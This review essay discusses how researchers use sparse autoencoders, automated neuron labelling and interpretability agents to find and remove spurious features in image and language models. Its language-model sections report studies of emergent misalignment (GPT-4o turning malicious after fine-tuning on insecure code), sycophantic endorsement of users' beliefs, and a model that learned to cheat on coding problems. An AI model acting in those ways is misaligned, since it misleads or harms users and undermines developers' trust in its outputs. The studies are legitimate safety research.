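CLIP is a model that matches images to text descriptions, and it can classify an image by choosing the best-matching class name. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) looked for latents in CLIP that carry an unwanted attribute. They selected every latent whose average activation was higher on training images with the attribute than on those without it by at least a threshold τ. They tried many values of τ on a validation set, then ablated the selected latents and measured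 accuracy on a separate test set.

No one had to read the latents, and the rule did not estimate their effect on the classifier. The researchers accounted for that effect when they chose the threshold τ. Under a strict criterion, they chose the value that gave the best overall and worst-group accuracy. Under a relaxed one, they allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4% if that helped the worst group.

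The experiments used two standard datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to classify gender while ignoring whether the person was blond. In Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto landscapes, the task was to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds while ignoring the background.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Unedited | Strict criterion | Relaxed criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
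| CelebA | 77.78 | 81.11 | 86.67 |
| Waterbirds | 22.43 | 24.61 | 36.6 |

The gains under the strict criterion are small. All the CelebA figures are multiples of 1/180, which suggests that the worst group contained 180 images, so the improvement from 77.78% to 81.11% would be six more correct answers. The 81.11% is also the best result from twelve layers, with the best autoencoder chosen for each layer, so luck may account for some of the gain. On Waterbirds, ablation under the strict criterion changed nothing in several layers, and even the result under the relaxed criterion is below the 50% expected from guessing. The same procedure helped less when applied to CLIP's own neurons, reaching at best 78.89% on CelebA and bringing no improvement on Waterbirds.

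The method worked better against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word such as "tiger" on a picture to change CLIP's answer. Joseph and colleagues added such words to ordinary images and selected latents by comparing activations with and without them. They then added latents with similar directions, bringing the total to 495 of the 49,152 in the dictionary. Ablating these raised accuracy on three sets of attacked images from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 0.7 percentage points. The results were close to those of the best earlier defence, which trains a special token to place before the class name. An automatic rule is practical here because inspecting 495 latents would be tedious. It also suits this fault because researchers can produce any number of matched pairs that differ only in the written word.

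An earlier experiment shows how much such rules depend on the features available to them. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) ranked the neurons in a network's final representation of Waterbirds images. Another model outlined the bird in each image. A neuron's score was how strongly the pixels inside the outline influenced its activation on average, minus the same average for the pixels outside. The researchers then trained a new linear classifier on only the highest-scoring neurons, which responded mostly to the bird.

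With ResNet-50, an older image network, keeping 100 of 2,048 neurons raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. With RegNetY, a larger network, keeping 350 neurons raised it from 83.5% to 88.0%. With DINOv2, a newer network trained on unlabeled images, keeping 100 neurons lowered it from 88.5% to 79.8%. Keeping 700, most of them, gave 88.6%, practically the same as keeping them all.

The likely reason is that each DINOv2 neuron mixes information about the bird and the background. The neurons' scores varied less than ResNet-50's, so none stood out as belonging to the background. A control with ResNet-50 supports this explanation. Darbinyan and colleagues applied a random rotation to its activations, which turns each neuron into a mixture of many, and repeated the selection. Accuracy on the worst group was then 55.8%, lower than with no selection.

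DINOv2's information about bird and background could be separated with a linear transformation learned from labels for both, but not neuron by neuron. A classifier trained on the bird part of the transformed features reached 93.5%. Measuring an edit's effect can show that the edit failed, as it did here, but it doesn't identify better features to edit.

### Choosing latents in a language model

A chatbot has no balanced set, so researchers have to collect and grade its answers to measure an edit's effect, and doing this for every feature takes a lot of work. OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment is the most developed attempt to deal with this problem. Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

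Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied it in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, using an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and recorded each latent's average activation.
2. They ranked the latents by how much their activation had increased and kept the top 1,000.
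3. They steered the original model with each of these latents, graded the answers with another model, and narrowed the list to the ten that caused the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.
4. They read the passages on which those ten were most active and gave the latents names.

The researchers interpreted the latents only after measuring their effects to determine which ones mattered. The strongest, latent 10, was active on speech by morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

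OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) used the same procedure on the latents whose activation had fallen most. Adding back the direction of the latent that had fallen furthest left both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in all the misaligned models. Steering with the other effective latents made the models less coherent. The names given afterwards to the ten strongest latents include several kinds of advice, but also "sad news" and "quotes in official announcements". A person choosing latents by name would probably not have picked those two, which is a reason to measure effects first.

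The procedure's second step is weak because a large rise in a latent's activation doesn't mean that the latent causes the misbehaviour. A latent that does cause it may rise too little to make the list, and then nobody steers with it. The method also requires two closely related models, one with the fault and one without. In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing gave these reasons for replacing activation differences with attribution scores in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*.

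Their version needs only the faulty model. They sampled answers to the same prompt until they had one that showed the unwanted behaviour and one that did not. For each latent direction d and each token of the prompt, they estimated how much harder the answer would be to produce if the activation along d returned to its usual level:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the list of activations, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the model's loss on an answer. The loss is high when the model assigns the answer a low probability. Suppose that for the bad answer g · d is −0.2, so the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit of activation along d, and that the activation is 3 units above average. Then δ = 0.6, so removing the excess would raise the loss by about 0.6. If δ for the acceptable answer is 0.1, the difference is 0.5, and the latent increases the probability of the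 bad answer more than that of the acceptable one. The researchers averaged these differences over tokens and pairs of answers and kept the 100 latents with the largest averages.

A single gradient calculation can estimate the effects of all two million latents, whereas removing each direction in turn would require a separate run of the model. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant over the range of the edit, so the researchers also steered with the selected latents and had GPT-5 grade the new answers.

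The method was tested with 35 pairs of answers on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, and with 148 pairs on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. In both cases, the 100 latents chosen by attribution included more that could steer a model towards or away from the behaviour than the 100 chosen by activation difference, and had a larger average effect. This is good evidence that a causal estimate makes a better first filter.

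The latent with the highest attribution difference was the same in both cases. Steering an otherwise well-behaved model with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, the largest effects of any latent on either list. The researchers examined it closely only after measuring these effects. GPT-5 described the passages that activated it as political argument and emotionally charged commentary, and the steered answers as provocative and incendiary, so they called it the "provocative" feature. Dupre la Tour and Mossing were surprised that one latent drove two such different faults. Someone looking for a cause of excessive agreement with users would have had little reason to start with political commentary.

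These experiments all began with a fault that the researchers knew about and could grade. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this made their task relatively easy. When they ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts, the toxic persona latent and three latents related to sarcasm still appeared among the top 100. But they had no way to do the steering step without a known misbehaviour to grade.

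### Finding the direction without naming the fault

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues try to remove that dependence by looking at how fine-tuning changes the weights. Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way, using small add-on matrices. In each matrix it finds the strongest pattern of change, made up of a direction the layer reads from its input and a direction it writes to its output. It then discards the fine-tuned weights and trains again from the start, removing from every update the part that lies along that pattern.

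GRASP prevents the model from learning to rely on the pattern without changing what it had already learned about it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider this an advantage over ablation, which removes a direction even when the model needs it for legitimate work. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, GRASP eliminated the misalignment caused by training on insecure code and kept 98% of the ordinarily fine-tuned model's performance on the task. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reduced misalignment from bad medical advice about fivefold. Training on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit posts had shifted another model's answers on unrelated political topics to the right, and GRASP more than halved that shift.

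The selection uses no labels or graded answers, only the assumption that the strongest pattern is the spurious one. The researchers prove that this holds approximately when the unwanted trait pushes the weights in a consistent direction across examples, the intended task is varied enough to spread its changes over many directions, and the original model did not already predict the link between trait and task. The last condition is plausible for a coding assistant that suddenly has to hide malicious intent in everything it writes. It is less plausible for a correlation like the one between gender and nursing, which will have appeared many times in a language model's original training data. When the conditions fail, the proof does not apply, and the strongest pattern could be part of the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that users can inspect the pattern and make "a domain-informed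 judgment" about whether to remove it.

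## The view that a machine-written label is enough

Developers may not have time to interpret features themselves. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues paid people to describe neurons in image networks for *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), and each description took about 30 seconds. At that pace, one person would need about 17,500 hours, or nearly nine years of full-time work, to label each of the 2.1 million latents in OpenAI's GPT-4o autoencoder once. Retraining the autoencoder would make many of those labels useless. If a model can interpret the features instead, its labels might provide the judgement that measuring a feature's effect does not, without the person that SHIFT needs.

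The argument from scale is weaker when an attribution score first shortens the list of features. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, SHIFT left at most 71 features for a person to read. Machine-written labels are more useful to a developer who wants to find every feature with certain content, such as all the neurons that respond to written text.

### Deleting neurons by their descriptions

Hernandez and colleagues built a system called MILAN that describes a neuron using the 15 images that activate it most, with the most active regions highlighted. They trained it on 60,000 descriptions that people had written for 20,000 neurons in seven image networks. Given the highlighted regions E, MILAN looks for the description d with the highest score:

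score = log p(d | E) − 0.2 · log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe those regions as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any neuron. The second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose a neuron responds to grass near animals. "Animals" might have a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 in general, which gives a score of −1.70. "Grass near animals" might have probabilities of 0.08 and 0.001, which give a higher score of −1.14, so MILAN selects it.

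To test whether such descriptions could guide a repair, the researchers built a classifier with a known fault. They trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Half of the training images had the correct class name written in a corner. In the adversarial test set, every image had a randomly chosen class name, which was usually wrong. The classifier scored 58.8% on this set, compared with 69.9% on images without the text.

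MILAN described 1,024 neurons, and 300 of the descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter". The researchers ablated each of these 300 neurons separately and measured how much accuracy fell on validation images that resembled the training data. They then ablated the neurons one after another, starting with those whose ablation had reduced accuracy least. After 13 ablations, accuracy on the adversarial images rose 4.9 points to 63.7%, which closed 44% of the gap.

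The descriptions accounted for most of this gain. When the researchers ranked all the neurons in the same way but ignored the descriptions, accuracy rose by less than one point. But they needed the adversarial images to find that ablating 13 neurons worked best. A developer without such images could stop when validation accuracy starts to fall without recovering. That would have meant ablating eight neurons, for a gain of 3.1 points. The researchers also already knew the fault when they chose the three search words, because they had added the text themselves.

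MILAN's descriptions could be badly wrong. It labelled one neuron "noodle dishes" when a person had seen yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects. It described a neuron for sea life as "similar color patterns", and one for crowds as "athletes". For a neuron that responded to both dog faces and cupcakes, it missed the cupcakes. A word search would miss a neuron with a vague label, so the fault would stay in place. An incomplete label is riskier, because someone who deleted all the "dog" neurons would also remove information about cupcakes without knowing it.

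Human descriptions are also an imperfect standard. Hernandez and colleagues compared descriptions using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning and gives identical texts a score of 1. On networks MILAN had not been trained on, its descriptions scored between 0.31 and 0.38 against human descriptions. Different people's descriptions of the same neuron scored only 0.17 to 0.27 against each other, although the two sets of figures may not be strictly comparable.

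### An agent that runs experiments

MILAN writes its label from images that already activate the neuron. If all of them show dogs on grass, they give little basis for telling whether the neuron is activated by the dog, the grass or only the two together. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) argued that labels made in one pass like this were useful almost exclusively for generating hypotheses. Their system, MAIA, also tests the hypotheses. It is an agent based on GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that accepts images and text.

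MAIA writes short Python programs that can call several tools:

- a search for the 15 ImageNet images that activate a neuron most
- a text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion, that makes new test images
- an image editor that follows written instructions
- a fresh copy of GPT-4V that describes images without knowing the current hypothesis
- a log of earlier experiments

MAIA usually starts with the ImageNet images and lists several hypotheses about what they have in common. It then writes a program to test them, receives the neuron's activations and images with the active regions highlighted, and revises the list. For example, it can generate a picture of a dog on grass, have the editor replace the dog with a lion, and compare the two activations. If the activation hardly changes, the neuron is not specific to dogs. MAIA repeats this until it is confident enough to give a final description.

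The researchers checked the descriptions on 85 artificial neurons they had built to respond to known concepts. Human judges saw the true concept and two descriptions, and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, and to a description by a human expert with the same tools in 53%. This is good evidence that MAIA could match experts on simple concepts. However, the artificial neurons could only represent things an object detector can find, such as stripes or a dog on a leash.

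On real neurons, the quality of MAIA's descriptions depended on the layer. Another model used each description to write prompts for images that should activate the neuron and images that should not. In the last stage of ResNet-152, a large image network, the average activation was 7.10 for the first set and 1.74 for the second, so the descriptions were informative. In an early stage, the averages were 0.78 and 0.69. Human experts' descriptions did worse there, with 0.46 and 0.64, which suggests that these neurons are hard for anyone to describe.

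### Keeping the neurons that recognise a breed

Rott Shaham and colleagues used MAIA to repair a ResNet-18 that classified four breeds of dog. The images came from Spawrious, a dataset of computer-generated pictures. In the training set, each breed appears mostly with one kind of background. The breeds and backgrounds are paired differently in the test set, on which the original classifier scored 73.1%.

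The final layer had 512 neurons. To reduce the work, the researchers first fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes most of the weights to zero. They adjusted the penalty until 50 neurons had non-zero weights. MAIA then ran experiments on each of the 50, classified it as "selective" for a single breed or "spurious", and kept 22. The researchers trained a new logistic regression on those 22, using images with the original spurious correlation.

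| Neurons used | Number | Images used to fit the last layer | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (original classifier) | 512 | Unbalanced | 73.1 |
| Top 50 by ℓ1 | 50 | Unbalanced | 77.9 |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | Unbalanced | 70.5 ± 5 |
| Top 22 by ℓ1 | 22 | Unbalanced | 75.7 |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | Unbalanced | 83.7 |
| Chosen by ℓ1, penalty tuned for accuracy | 147 | Balanced | 83.0 |
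| Top 22 by ℓ1 | 22 | Balanced | 86.5 |

The random choices came from the same shortlist as MAIA's, so they provide the control that SHIFT's biography experiment lacked. MAIA's selection beat their average by 13 points, so its verdicts contained information about which neurons to keep. It beat the ℓ1 ranking with the same number of neurons by eight points. The researchers reported only one selection by MAIA, so it isn't clear how much the result would vary if the agent repeated its experiments.

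Fitting the last layer on a balanced set of only 320 images gave about the same accuracy as MAIA's selection when the researchers tuned the penalty, and higher accuracy when they limited the classifier to 22 neurons. A developer who could obtain 320 images with the right mixture of breeds and backgrounds would therefore not have needed the agent.

Such images would have been easy to obtain here. MAIA made its test images with Stable Diffusion v1.5, and the whole Spawrious dataset was generated with v1.4. A developer could have used Stable Diffusion to make images of every breed in every environment, then trained on them. The experiment does not include this baseline, which would probably be the hardest for MAIA to beat. MAIA's approach seems more useful for faults where researchers can make a few informative test cases but not a representative training set.

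### What the prompt had already told the agent

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* says that the researchers never told MAIA what the spurious correlations were, and the full prompt in the appendix confirms this. The prompt doesn't state, for example, that one breed usually appeared in snow. But it names the four breeds and all five environments in the training images (beach, desert, muddy park, jungle and snow), and defines a neuron as spurious if its activation depends on anything unrelated to dogs. A person had therefore decided what the classifier should use, and MAIA had to check each neuron against that decision. The prompt also strongly hinted at where to look, since the environments were the only thing it listed besides the breeds.

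According to the prompt, MAIA should classify a neuron as spurious when in doubt, and "even if you are not entirely sure what the neuron activates for". MAIA could therefore reject a neuron without being able to label it. Such a decision is closer to measuring how a neuron responds when the background changes than to reading a description of it, so the repair's success is only partly evidence for machine-written labels.

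The rule was also stricter than the task required. It counted a neuron as spurious if the neuron responded to more than one breed, even if it did not respond to the background. A neuron for short legs, for example, would respond to both corgis and dachshunds. It would help tell these breeds from Labradors, but MAIA would have had to reject it. On Spawrious, the classifier could evidently do without such neurons. Losing them might do more harm in a task with hundreds of similar classes.

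Rott Shaham and colleagues write that MAIA "augments, but does not replace, human oversight". Its image tools sometimes failed to follow instructions, such as a request to replace a person with a vase, and the failed images misled it. MAIA also showed confirmation bias. In one case, after generating a single underwater image that activated a neuron more strongly than any real photograph had, it wrote an overly specific label without further tests. Better tools reduced some of these problems. MAIA's descriptions became more predictive when the researchers replaced Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, a newer image generator.

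### A language model as SHIFT's inspector

SHIFT is a natural place to try a machine-written judgement, because the person's task is already narrow: to decide whether a feature is relevant to a profession. Karvonen and colleagues measured their LLM judge's agreement with human raters, 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

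If the judge and the human raters each called half of the latents related to a concept, they would agree on 50% of them by chance. The kappa of 0.44 for gender would then mean 72% agreement, or 14 disagreements in a list of 50 latents. The kappa of 0.58 for profession would mean 79% agreement, or about ten disagreements. Agreement on new latents could be lower, because the researchers had tuned the judge's instructions on labelled examples.

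The judge's most common error was to miss a connection and give a related latent a score of 0. Karvonen and colleagues compensated by counting any latent that scored 1 or higher as related, although their scoring guide reserves a 1 for latents with no directly related examples.

How much a missed connection matters depends on the selection rule. If the rule ablates latents related to gender, a missed gender latent stays on and the repair is incomplete. SHIFT's rule ablates latents unrelated to profession, so it switches off a missed profession latent and the classifier loses information it needs. The judge's instructions add to this risk by requiring it to rate a latent as unrelated to every concept if it can't find a coherent description. Under SHIFT's rule, that would remove the uninterpretable latents, which Marks and colleagues had deliberately left on.

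The judge can also score a latent too highly when its connection to the profession is loose. One worked example in its instructions gives the highest possible score for "filmmaker" to a latent that is active on words about television and broadcasting. Television and film are related, but a latent for radio stations and news channels may contribute little to recognising a filmmaker's biography. The judge is given only a few passages and words for each latent, so it has to rely on topic. Unlike MAIA, it cannot run experiments to find out more.

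### Carrying human labels over to other models

People could also label the features of one model and let an algorithm find the same features in others. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) did this for ImageNet classifiers with a method called SpuFix. In one of its examples, many training photographs for the hummingbird class show a bird feeder, and classifiers learned to label images of a feeder with no bird as "hummingbird".

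The researchers used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes in images, which they expected to make it easier to interpret. For each class, they split the network's score into a constant and a sum of contributions α from different directions in the last layer. One direction for "hummingbird" corresponded to the feeder. A person looked at ten directions per class, each with five training photographs, an image generated to maximise α, and maps of the most relevant regions. This took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in all. A second person checked the 337 directions the first had marked as spurious and agreed on 322, spread over 233 classes.

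SpuFix then removes the support that these directions give to the class:

new score = old score − sum of max(α, 0) over the spurious directions

If the score for "hummingbird" is 9 and the feeder direction contributes 4, the edit lowers the score to 5. If the feeder direction contributes −1, the score stays at 9. The edit is more limited than ablation, which would also remove negative contributions.

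SpuFix can repair a different classifier without anyone having to label anything in the new network. It runs the new network on the same hummingbird photographs and looks for the direction in that network's last layer that varies most closely with α in the original network. To find this direction, it subtracts the new network's average activations from its activations on each photograph, multiplies the result by that photograph's α, and adds up the products. Photographs with a prominent feeder have a large α, so they contribute most to the sum, which points towards whatever the new network computes when a feeder is present. SpuFix then removes the positive contributions of this direction as before.

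Neuhaus and colleagues report that this consistently reduced reliance on the spurious features, with a negligible effect on ordinary accuracy, even in networks with a very different architecture. To measure this reliance, they collected web images that showed only the spurious object, such as a feeder without a hummingbird. The test matters because matching alone doesn't guarantee that the new direction has the same meaning. If hummingbirds at feeders tend to hover in a particular pose, the matched direction could represent the pose as well. Humans have therefore verified the labels only for the original network, and the labels for the other networks are inferred from the matching.

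The method also can't find faults that the original network didn't have. Thirteen hours of human work can help repair many classifiers, but only for the 322 features on the list.

### Agents that check their own descriptions

Since MAIA, researchers have worked on agents that detect when a description is wrong. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, October 2025) presents SAIA, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA investigates what a whole image model relies on, rather than what a single feature represents, and it doesn't edit the model.

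SAIA starts with experiments like MAIA's and reaches a provisional conclusion, for example that a model recognises teddy bears by their educational settings. A separate copy of the language model then writes prompts for images that should score high if the conclusion is right, and for images that should score low. An image generator produces the images, and the model under study scores them. If the two groups' scores are too close, SAIA looks for a better explanation and starts again. In the teddy bear example, it found that images of children interacting with the toy scored highest. Most investigations ended after two to four rounds.

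Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models they had built to depend on known attributes, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores when the background is not a beach. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better with each round. They also did better than MILAN-style labels, a MAIA-style agent, and the best of ten MAIA-style attempts. But this measure is close to the check SAIA uses to decide whether to continue, so the improvement over rounds is partly a result of SAIA's design. When a language model instead compared the descriptions with the true dependency, it preferred SAIA's in only about 60% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference.

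SAIA's descriptions were less accurate for models with unexpected dependencies, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly to men wearing aprons than to women wearing them, although they still improved over the rounds. Li and colleagues think that the language model's assumptions may limit which hypotheses it considers. This is a serious weakness for finding spurious signals, because developers most need help with faults that nobody would expect.

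Li and colleagues also built ten models that each depended on two attributes. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five models that required them together, but in only one of the five that responded to either. A MAIA-style agent never found both. The researchers suggest that the agents stop searching once they find one attribute that explains the scores. A polysemantic neuron behaves much like a model that responds to either of two things, so an agent labelling it would probably make the same mistake.

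*NeuronScope* (2026) describes a way to avoid this error for neurons in language models. Its agents sort a neuron's activations into several groups, write a description for each, and choose the description that best predicts the neuron's activation on text they did not use to write it. If a neuron responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, this should make the cupcakes harder to miss. A developer would then at least know what else the edit might affect, or could ablate the neuron only on inputs in the unwanted group, though the method would not by itself make the neuron safer to ablate.

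Other researchers have started to use machine-written labels directly for edits. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) splits the weights in CLIP's last four layers into 4,096 directions, which its authors consider too many to inspect by hand. An algorithm describes each direction with up to five concepts, and GPT-5-mini rates from 1 to 5 how closely these concepts relate to "background" or "location". The paper switches off every direction that scores 3 or higher, to try to make CLIP less sensitive to the landscapes in the Waterbirds dataset.

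In this selection, a person only names the unwanted signal and sets the threshold. The procedure uses only the concept list, so anything the five concepts leave out cannot affect the decision. A direction that scores 3 because it represents water could also help the model recognise a duck. Darbinyan and colleagues found that DINOv2's neurons mixed bird and background in this way. If CLIP's directions do the same, even an accurate rating would not separate the two signals.

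## The view that features should locate the fault and other means repair it

A developer can use a latent that carries an unwanted signal to identify what is wrong, then change the training data or retrain the model instead of editing the latent. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) make the main argument for this approach in *Position*. They hold that sparse autoencoders may be weak tools for acting on known concepts but are strong tools for discovering unknown ones. If they are right, the dispute over who must label a feature before it is ablated concerns the wrong remedy.

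### Known and unknown concepts

The distinction depends on whether a concept is the input to a task or its output. Sycophancy is an input when someone sets out to make a model less sycophantic, while someone who asks what makes people click on a headline is looking for a concept as the output. Peng and colleagues call a concept of the second kind unknown, even if everyone understands it. A researcher may know what surprise is, for example, without knowing that it predicts clicks.

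Their survey places the negative results about autoencoders in the first group. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Those that read an autoencoder's latents did no better than those that read the model's activations directly, even when training examples were scarce or mislabelled. Peng and colleagues point out that an autoencoder's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so this result is not very surprising. Attempts to remove a model's knowledge of biosecurity and to steer models towards chosen topics were also disappointing. After some of these findings, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave autoencoders a lower priority.

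The positive results come from open-ended searches. In one, researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of news headlines, selected the latents that predicted readers' engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than topic modelling or asking a language model directly, and raters found them more helpful. In another, researchers studied how a model wrote a rhyming couplet. A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line ending in that word, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. Further interventions confirmed this.

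A third example is closer to repair. Researchers used an autoencoder to identify which properties of chatbot answers predicted human preferences in training data, and found that people often preferred toxic answers. A developer who knows this can remove or relabel the comparisons that favor toxic answers before training, without editing the model.

Discovery still needs a label, but a wrong label does less damage there than in editing. Once a latent suggests a concept, researchers can mark the data for that concept directly and test whether the concept predicts the outcome, without using the latent again. If the latent misses half the texts that contain the concept, this test can reveal the problem, whereas an edit to the latent would miss those texts. In the biography example, a latent described as "female pronouns" would lead a developer to count pronouns and see that they almost perfectly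 separate the nurses from the professors.

A feature that nobody can describe gives no such lead. This view therefore depends more on descriptions than does the view that a measured effect is enough, even though it requires less of each label.

Peng and colleagues cite increasingly positive results for latents on known concepts and do not claim that latents are useless there. Some successes also involve both discovering an unknown concept and acting on it. Researchers at OpenAI did not know in advance that a toxic persona drove emergent misalignment, but after discovering the persona's latent they used it to suppress the misalignment.

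### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Much of the case against acting through latents rests on a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, and tried to make the models bring each concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model scored every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three criteria: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

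score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. An answer with a zero on any criterion gets zero, so a method can't win by filling every answer with the concept until the text becomes nonsense. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

| Method | Average score (0–2) | Win rate against latents (%) |
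|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.741 | 89.0 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | 0.676 | 88.8 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small add-on matrices) | 0.615 | 82.5 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained on examples) | 0.543 | 81.8 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 58.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder latent | 0.165 | 50.0 |

Answers steered with latents scored 0.165 on average. The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so at least 83% of these answers failed completely on at least one criterion. Prompting did far better, and its lead over the other methods was largest on the 9B model.

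The table is weaker evidence against editing activations in general. LoReFT, which came second, changes activations, although Wu and colleagues group it with fine-tuning. ReFT-r1, which adds a single direction, scored more than three times as high as the latents. Both methods learned their edits from labelled examples of the concept, whereas the autoencoder learned its directions without being trained for any particular use.

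Bad labels may account for some of the failure. The concept list came from machine-written labels, which Wu and colleagues say often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. So they used their training examples to choose the latent that best detected each concept. This raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Choosing a latent that detected a concept well was evidently not enough to find one that could produce it.

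AxBench measures how well a method adds a requested topic, whereas a developer repairing a model usually wants to remove something. Prompting has an advantage when the task is to mention baseball, because developers train these models to follow instructions. It's harder to write a prompt that removes a signal nobody has identified.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give the most direct reply in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. For example, they labelled a latent "baseball" if it was active on most posts with that tag and few others. They then discarded latents with low scores on a separate estimate of steering ability, kept the 50 best matches between latents and tags, and chose a steering strength for each. These latents came close to LoRA's performance in AxBench but fell short of prompting.

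This shows that AxBench underestimated the best latents. But Jørgensen and Hansen could choose latents and concepts that matched well, while Wu and colleagues had to steer with the concepts on their list. A developer repairing a model is in a position more like that of Wu and colleagues, because the fault determines the concept and there may be no good latent for it.

### A signal spread too thinly to edit

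Some useful information may not be available in any small set of latents. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) studied whether language models with about seven billion parameters encode whether their answers to multiple-choice questions are right. They wanted to improve accuracy and calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is correct. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 0.8, 80% of those answers are right.

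The researchers selected 300 latents by how often they were active and how closely they tracked correctness, then ablated them one at a time. Each ablation changed calibration error by about 0.01 percentage points on average. Ablating single latents could miss a signal that several share, so the researchers also steered with groups of 50 to 300, but this did not help either. With the top 128, accuracy fell by 0.12 points and calibration error rose by 0.14.

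Their own method, CORAL, uses the whole list of activations. A small neural network takes the activations for each answer option and predicts how far the model's probability for that option is from the ideal, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. CORAL then adds these predicted corrections to the probabilities. Suppose the model gives four options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the predicted corrections are −0.2, +0.2, 0 and 0. The new probabilities are 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, so the answer changes from the first option to the second.

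On a broad test of knowledge, CORAL raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 61.3% to 64.2% and cut its calibration error from 18.5% to 3.3%. A version trained on two sets of questions also improved results on four other sets without further training.

The comparison is imperfect because CORAL corrects the model's output probabilities rather than its activations, and because it learned from at least 8,400 questions with known answers. The latents' failure is still informative, since the same layer contained enough information for a supervised method to use. If a spurious signal is spread out in this way, an inspector could label every latent correctly and still find no small set worth ablating. However, CORAL needs a fixed set of answers to choose from, so it is not a general alternative for a chatbot.

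### Repair with good examples

Fine-tuning can repair a model quickly when the developer knows what good behaviour looks like. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 steps, about 120 examples by their count, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned, although the advice had nothing to do with the insecure code.

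The repair was incomplete. On a wider set of tests, every type of misbehaviour became less common, but some types were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the model trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated good examples mainly suppress the spread of misalignment, while examples from the original domain do more to reverse the training that caused it.

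Steering can produce a similar reduction. Steering with OpenAI's "helpful assistant" latent also left under 1% of answers misaligned. But steering has to continue whenever the model runs, and it changes the activations on every token, including those in harmless conversations, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights once. If a few hundred easily written examples can repair a fault, there seems little reason to prefer continual steering.

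The toxic persona latent also served as a warning sign, a use that fits Peng and colleagues' distinction better. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples. Misalignment appeared in their tests only once the share of bad examples reached a level between 25% and 75%, but the latent's activation had already risen substantially at 5%. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test. A developer could use such a warning to find and remove the bad examples. However, the researchers already knew which latent to watch, so the result doesn't show that the warning would work for an unfamiliar fault.

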